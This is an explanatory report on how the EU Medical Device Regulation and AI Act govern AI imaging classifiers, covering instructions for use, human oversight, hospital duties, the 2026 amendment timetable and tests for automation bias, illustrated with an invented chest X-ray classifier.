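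PRAIM covered more kinds of machine but only women aged 50 to 69 without symptoms. Its subgroup results are broken down by age, breast density and screening round, so a clinic can't use them to check how well the software works on its own make of machine. Both studies used two-dimensional mammograms. AITIC included tomosynthesis, but *ESR Essentials*, the European Society of Breast Imaging's practice recommendations, still describes the number of tomosynthesis studies as limited.

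The results also don't transfer easily to countries such as the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. With no second reading to save, AI could only help the single reader or replace them. Korea's AI-STREAM study is more relevant to these countries. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, single readers in the study found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without, with no significant change in recalls.

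Nobody knows yet how these arrangements perform over repeated rounds of screening. The gain in cancers found rose from 20% in MASAI's first analysis to 29% in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the software and come to trust it more. Lång and colleagues warn that growing trust could turn into over-reliance. They are keeping the trial's mammograms so they can run newer versions of the software on them. This will show how a new version scores them, but not how radiologists would respond to its scores.

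## European law on instructions for use and human oversight

Two European laws cover a diagnostic imaging classifier. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) already applies to any product sold for a medical purpose, with or without AI. The AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, adds requirements specific to AI and places duties on hospitals as well as manufacturers. Its main requirements for medical devices don't apply until August 2028.

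An invented product can show how the laws fit together. It scores adult chest X-rays for collapsed lungs and lung tumours, and shows the radiologist the score and a mark on the image. It has a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that the product meets EU law.

### Why the classifier counts as high-risk

The MDR puts devices in classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of increasing risk. Software that informs a diagnosis is at least class IIa, or higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Manufacturers of devices in class IIa or above need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation with government authority to check devices.

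The AI Act relies on this classification. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and a third party must assess the product. Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* that AI devices in class IIa and above are therefore automatically high-risk. The high-risk label does not depend on how often the classifier is wrong. It also does not change the device's MDR class, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), which explains the EU's official guidance on combining the two laws.

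Amendments in 2026 narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude software used only for convenience or efficiency. This change probably wouldn't help a company that argues its triage software merely reorders a worklist, because the software is itself a medical device and doesn't need to be a safety component to be covered.

The rules are less clear for a hospital that builds a classifier for its own patients. The MDR may exempt the classifier from the notified body's check, and without that check it may not be high-risk. A commentary for radiologists, *The AI Act* (2025), points out that another article of the law suggests that it is. The commentary recommends that hospitals follow the high-risk requirements until the European Commission clarifies the matter.

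### What Article 13 requires in the instructions

Article 13 lists what the manufacturer must tell the hospital. The entries on the right are invented:

| Required content | Entry for the chest X-ray classifier |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer's identity and contact details | Name, address and a contact for reporting errors |
| Intended purpose | "Helps radiologists find collapsed lungs and lung tumours on frontal chest X-rays of adults." |
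| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and anything known or foreseeable that could affect them | "At a threshold of 40, detected 184 of 200 collapsed lungs (92%), but only 68 of 80 (85%) in patients without a chest drain." |
| Known or foreseeable risks, including from foreseeable misuse | "Treating an unmarked X-ray as normal could delay treatment of a collapsed lung." |
| Ability to explain the output, where applicable | "The mark shows where the score was highest, but not why." |
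| Performance for specific groups of people, when appropriate | "Aged 18 to 40: 27 of 30 collapsed lungs detected." |
| Input requirements and information about the data, when appropriate | Compatible X-ray machines; hospitals that supplied training and test images |
| Help with interpreting the output, where applicable | "A score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of disease." |
| Changes the manufacturer planned before the first assessment | "None." |
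| Human oversight measures | The features and procedures under Article 14 |
| Hardware, expected lifetime, maintenance and updates | "Check the threshold on local X-rays after replacing an X-ray machine." |
| How to collect, store and interpret logs, where relevant | File location, format and meaning of each field |

Article 13 is stronger than the FDA's draft guidance because it covers "foreseeable" limitations, while the guidance covers known ones. A manufacturer that trained its classifier almost entirely on one company's machines can foresee problems with another company's machines, even if it never tested the classifier on them. It would have a hard time justifying leaving those problems out of the instructions for use.

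The phrase "when appropriate" lets a manufacturer argue that results by age or sex aren't needed, much as "as applicable" does in the US rules. Article 13 also doesn't require case counts or confidence intervals, so a manufacturer could print "85%" without revealing that it tested 20 patients.

The MDR already requires instructions to include warnings, contraindications and limitations of use. Article 13 mainly adds detail about accuracy, patient groups and oversight. *Guiding AI in radiology* (Kotter, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2025) sets out the European Society of Radiology's recommendations on the Act. It recommends that manufacturers put the key information in a model card, including the age, sex, ethnicity and other illnesses of the patients in the training data, and that hospitals know which profession the product is for. Training demographics are useful, but they don't replace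 results for each group, since a classifier can do badly on a group that was well represented in training.

The 2026 amendments also require a firm to disclose its AI's "known limitations and failure modes" to any company that modifies the AI and becomes its legal provider, unless the original firm has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers of AI models must agree in writing what information they will give the manufacturer of a high-risk product. This should help companies that build a classifier on somebody else's foundation model, which US manufacturers raised as a problem with the FDA.

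### What Article 14 requires people to be able to do

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the manufacturer must design the classifier so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The manufacturer can build safeguards into the software or specify procedures for the hospital. Both kinds of measure must suit the product's risks, its autonomy and the setting.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reproduce the article, which lists five things that overseers must be able to do. Here is one way to put each into practice:

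| Overseers must be able to | Feature of the classifier | Hospital procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Understand its abilities and limits, and detect malfunctions and unexpected results | A notice beside the score when an X-ray comes from a machine with lower measured accuracy; a weekly chart of the share flagged on each machine | A named medical physicist checks the chart and investigates sudden changes |
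| Remain aware of automation bias | The result stays hidden until the radiologist records a first opinion | Radiologists practise on old X-rays with wrong results and see how often they followed them |
| Interpret the output correctly | "No mark above threshold" instead of "normal", and a separate "not analysed" message | Training covers real misses and false alarms |
| Decide not to use the result, or disregard, override or reverse it | Rejecting a mark takes no more clicks than accepting it | Written policy lets a radiologist overrule the software without asking anyone |
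| Intervene, or stop the system safely | A switch turns the classifier off throughout the hospital, removes pending results and labels new X-rays "AI off" | Somebody on every shift can use the switch, and staff practise working without the software |

Stopping a classifier is less simple than stopping a machine with moving parts. If the marks just disappear, a radiologist may think the software has checked the X-ray and found nothing. The same confusion can arise with unflagged stroke scans. The "AI off" label makes the stop safe by showing that the software is not checking the X-ray.

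Hiding the result until the radiologist has an opinion is reasonable, but the experimental support for it is weak, as Pesapane's mammography results showed. The practice sessions may help more because they show radiologists their own mistakes.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to read every scan. Two people must confirm a match made by remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control, but the article has no equivalent rule for medical images. The commentary *The AI Act* concludes that the law permits autonomous use with suitable oversight, though nobody has defined what is suitable for each level of autonomy.

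In a case study of prostate MRI by Shojaei and colleagues, software gives the final answer on scans it classifies with high confidence as free of significant cancer, and radiologists read the rest. Shojaei and colleagues argue that checking every scan would defeat the purpose, and suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the ones the software has cleared. They point out that "oversight" could mean verifying each result or making sure that the system as a whole works properly. The distinction matters for a patient whose cancer the software missed, because a random sample would probably not include that scan.

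### The hospital's duties under Article 26

Under the AI Act, a hospital that uses the classifier is a "deployer". Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the manufacturer's instructions, so it can't use the invented classifier on children. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior doctor who needs a consultant's permission to reject a result arguably lacks that authority.

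The hospital has to make sure the images are suitable for the classifier's purpose, to the extent that it controls them. Software can do much of this by checking the view, the machine and the patient's age before sending an X-ray to the classifier. The hospital then has to make sure that someone promptly reads the X-rays that fail the check.

The hospital must monitor the classifier while it is in use. If the hospital has reason to think that using the product as instructed could put patients at risk, it must suspend use and tell the manufacturer and the authorities. After a serious incident, it must tell the manufacturer first. The manufacturer then has to report to the authority within 15 days in most cases, or within 10 if a patient died. Unlike the AI Act, the MDR also requires manufacturers to report significant increases in minor incidents, so hospitals should tell them about small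 problems as well.

Article 26 requires the hospital to keep the classifier's automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is too short for a product that looks for lung tumours, because a patient may not learn of a missed tumour until a year or more after the X-ray. By then the hospital could have legally deleted the record of what the software reported, unless another law required it to keep the log longer. A sensible hospital would keep the logs for several years.

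The AI Act requires hospitals to inform employees about any use of high-risk AI. Its duty to inform the people affected, in this case patients, covers only the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and exam marking, so it excludes a device that is high-risk only because of the MDR. Kotter and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that hospitals must inform patients about any use of high-risk AI. A hospital may still have to tell patients under national law, and doing so would usually be good practice.

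Article 4 has required hospitals to address their staff's "AI literacy" since February 2025. The 2026 amendments weakened this duty. Hospitals must now take measures to support AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires overseers to be competent, so the change doesn't excuse a hospital from training radiologists on the classifier.

The amendments also allow hospitals, exceptionally, to process sensitive data such as patients' ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias that could harm people. Hospitals must protect the data and delete it afterwards. The law doesn't require them to check for bias.

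This work takes time, and Shojaei and colleagues warn that radiology departments may need dedicated staff for it. Kotter and colleagues argue that end users shouldn't have to do all the monitoring themselves. They would like to use the European Health Data Space, a planned system for sharing health data, to track performance across many hospitals. The society returned to the subject in Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues' *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (2025).

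### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The original Act would have applied these requirements to medical devices from August 2027. Lawmakers postponed them by a year, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council, which represents national governments, approved it on 29 June. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

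The official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets these dates:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws such as the MDR |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission rules on which overlapping requirements to limit |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for guidance and a template for manufacturers' monitoring plans |
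| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements begin for the uses in Annex III |
| January 2028 | Deadline for the MDR's notified bodies to apply for authorisation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements begin for AI in regulated products, including the chest X-ray classifier |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Imaging triage software could face the earlier deadline of December 2027, eight months before the later one. Annex III includes systems for sorting emergency patients, and Kotter and colleagues asked the Commission to clarify whether imaging triage counts. When they wrote, the answer affected how much scrutiny a product would face, and it may now also affect the product's deadline.

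Many classifiers will be exempt from the 2028 requirements, at least for a while. A manufacturer that sold at least one copy of a model before 2 August 2028 can keep selling it without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. The exemption also covers hospitals, which would have no Article 26 duties for that product. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2030 regardless, which may include systems for some public hospitals.

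Manufacturers therefore have an incentive not to fix a classifier's poor performance on one type of scanner, because retraining it could count as a significant change and trigger the full requirements. The MDR limits the harm by still requiring manufacturers to correct unsafe devices, but mediocre performance on one type of scanner may not count as unsafe.

The requirements could also be narrowed before they take effect. The Commission has to identify where product laws already give at least equivalent protection, and it can then limit parts of the AI Act. Article 13 is an obvious candidate because the MDR has its own rules on instructions. Article 14 should be less likely to be limited because, as Shojaei and colleagues found, the MDR has no specific requirement for human oversight. The Commission can't use this power to limit Article 26.

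In December 2025 the Commission separately proposed revising the MDR and moving medical devices to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act. This could matter much more, because most of the Act, including Articles 13, 14 and 26, doesn't apply directly to products listed there. The July 2026 amendments moved machinery to Section B and required the Commission to write equivalent rules into machinery law. They did not move medical devices, so the date for the classifier remains 2 August 2028 unless lawmakers agree to move them too.

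### Does awareness of automation bias prevent it?

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They find it odd that the article singles out automation bias, since overseers may also trust the software too little. The wording is also weak, because the manufacturer only has to enable people to "remain aware" of the bias, not to reduce it. A manufacturer could easily treat this as a duty to add a paragraph to the manual.

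Judging by the experiments with planted errors, such a paragraph would probably achieve very little, although those experiments hardly tested specific warnings.

Another problem is that Article 14 gives the job of countering automation bias only to the manufacturer, when the hospital should share it. Tiredness, workload and task complexity all contribute to this bias. The manufacturer controls the screen and the instructions, but the hospital decides how many X-rays a radiologist reads on a night shift.

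Laux and Ruschemeier argue for a stricter reading of the law. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so in their view a warning that helps nobody doesn't comply. They think hospitals share the duty, because Article 26 requires competent overseers with the necessary support. This reading is sensible, though no court has confirmed it. Awareness of automation bias is only one of the five items in Article 14. A radiologist who knows that the classifier misses collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain has something specific to check, which a general reminder about human psychology doesn't provide.

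Proving a violation would still be difficult. One missed tumour doesn't show automation bias, since the radiologist might have missed it without the software. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine the working conditions and the time stamps on decisions. Time stamps are only weak evidence, though. A report signed two seconds after the result appeared would look suspicious, but an experienced radiologist can read a normal X-ray quickly.

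They also worry that overseers must often judge questions with no agreed right answer, such as whether a hiring decision was fair. In imaging, however, a biopsy or later scan will often show whether the patient had a tumour, so researchers can measure how often radiologists follow a classifier's wrong results.

### Ways to test oversight

One of the two approaches that Langer and colleagues compare is a checklist audit, in which an auditor asks whether the hospital has told overseers about automation bias, trained them on the system's limits and given them a stop button. Such an audit is inexpensive and can find problems worth knowing about, such as a missing stop button. But a hospital could pass every item while its radiologists accepted nearly everything the software reported.

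The alternative is to run an experiment in which overseers work with the system and researchers count how many errors they catch. For the chest X-ray classifier, ten radiologists could read 40 old X-rays with tumours, half of which the software had missed, mixed with normal ones. They would read them once unaided and again with the software some weeks later. The results might be:

| Tumours | Found without the software | Found with it |
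|---|---|---|
| 20 that the software detects | 150 of 200 readings (75%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| 20 that the software misses | 140 of 200 readings (70%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

The drop from 70% to 50% measures the software's harmful influence. If the manufacturer adds a warning and the figure is still 50% with a new group of radiologists, the warning has failed, even if it meets the checklist. The test should also include enough normal X-rays to show whether the warning causes more false alarms.

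The software may still be worth using after a bad result on this test. If the classifier misses 10% of tumours in ordinary use, radiologists with these results would find 86% of all tumours with it and 74.5% without it. The software would do more harm than good only if it missed more than about 43% of tumours. However, the law requires effective oversight, and a hospital shouldn't describe its radiologists as a reliable check on the software when they miss half of the tumours it misses.

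Experiments like this are expensive, and Langer and colleagues point out that the results may not apply in another setting. It is also unclear how often to repeat the experiments, for example after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods by running an experiment when the checklist doesn't give a clear answer. For a product sold to hundreds of hospitals, it would make more sense for the manufacturer to run the full experiment on each major version. Hospitals could then use the checklist and a shorter set of test X-rays during training.

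The European Society of Radiology recommends research into mental load, to find out how much work a radiologist can do before oversight stops being effective. Such research could eventually give hospitals a limit on X-rays per shift, though the society doesn't propose one. The society also calls for indirect measures of oversight quality, and for regular training and recertification of radiologists with or without AI. Testing radiologists without the software is a good idea, because those who can no longer find a tumour themselves can't catch the tumours the software misses.

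Technical standards should eventually settle which of these tests a manufacturer needs. A product that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. In April 2025, according to Langer and colleagues, European and international bodies were still drafting standards relevant to oversight, including ISO/IEC 42105. Fifteen months later, lawmakers were still citing delays in the standards as a reason to postpone the Act's requirements.

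Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that manufacturers have to keep up with new findings. This would prevent a standard from continuing to require a remedy that later proves useless. But a manufacturer could cite whichever studies favoured its design, so the standard should also require results from the product itself, including cases where the software was wrong.
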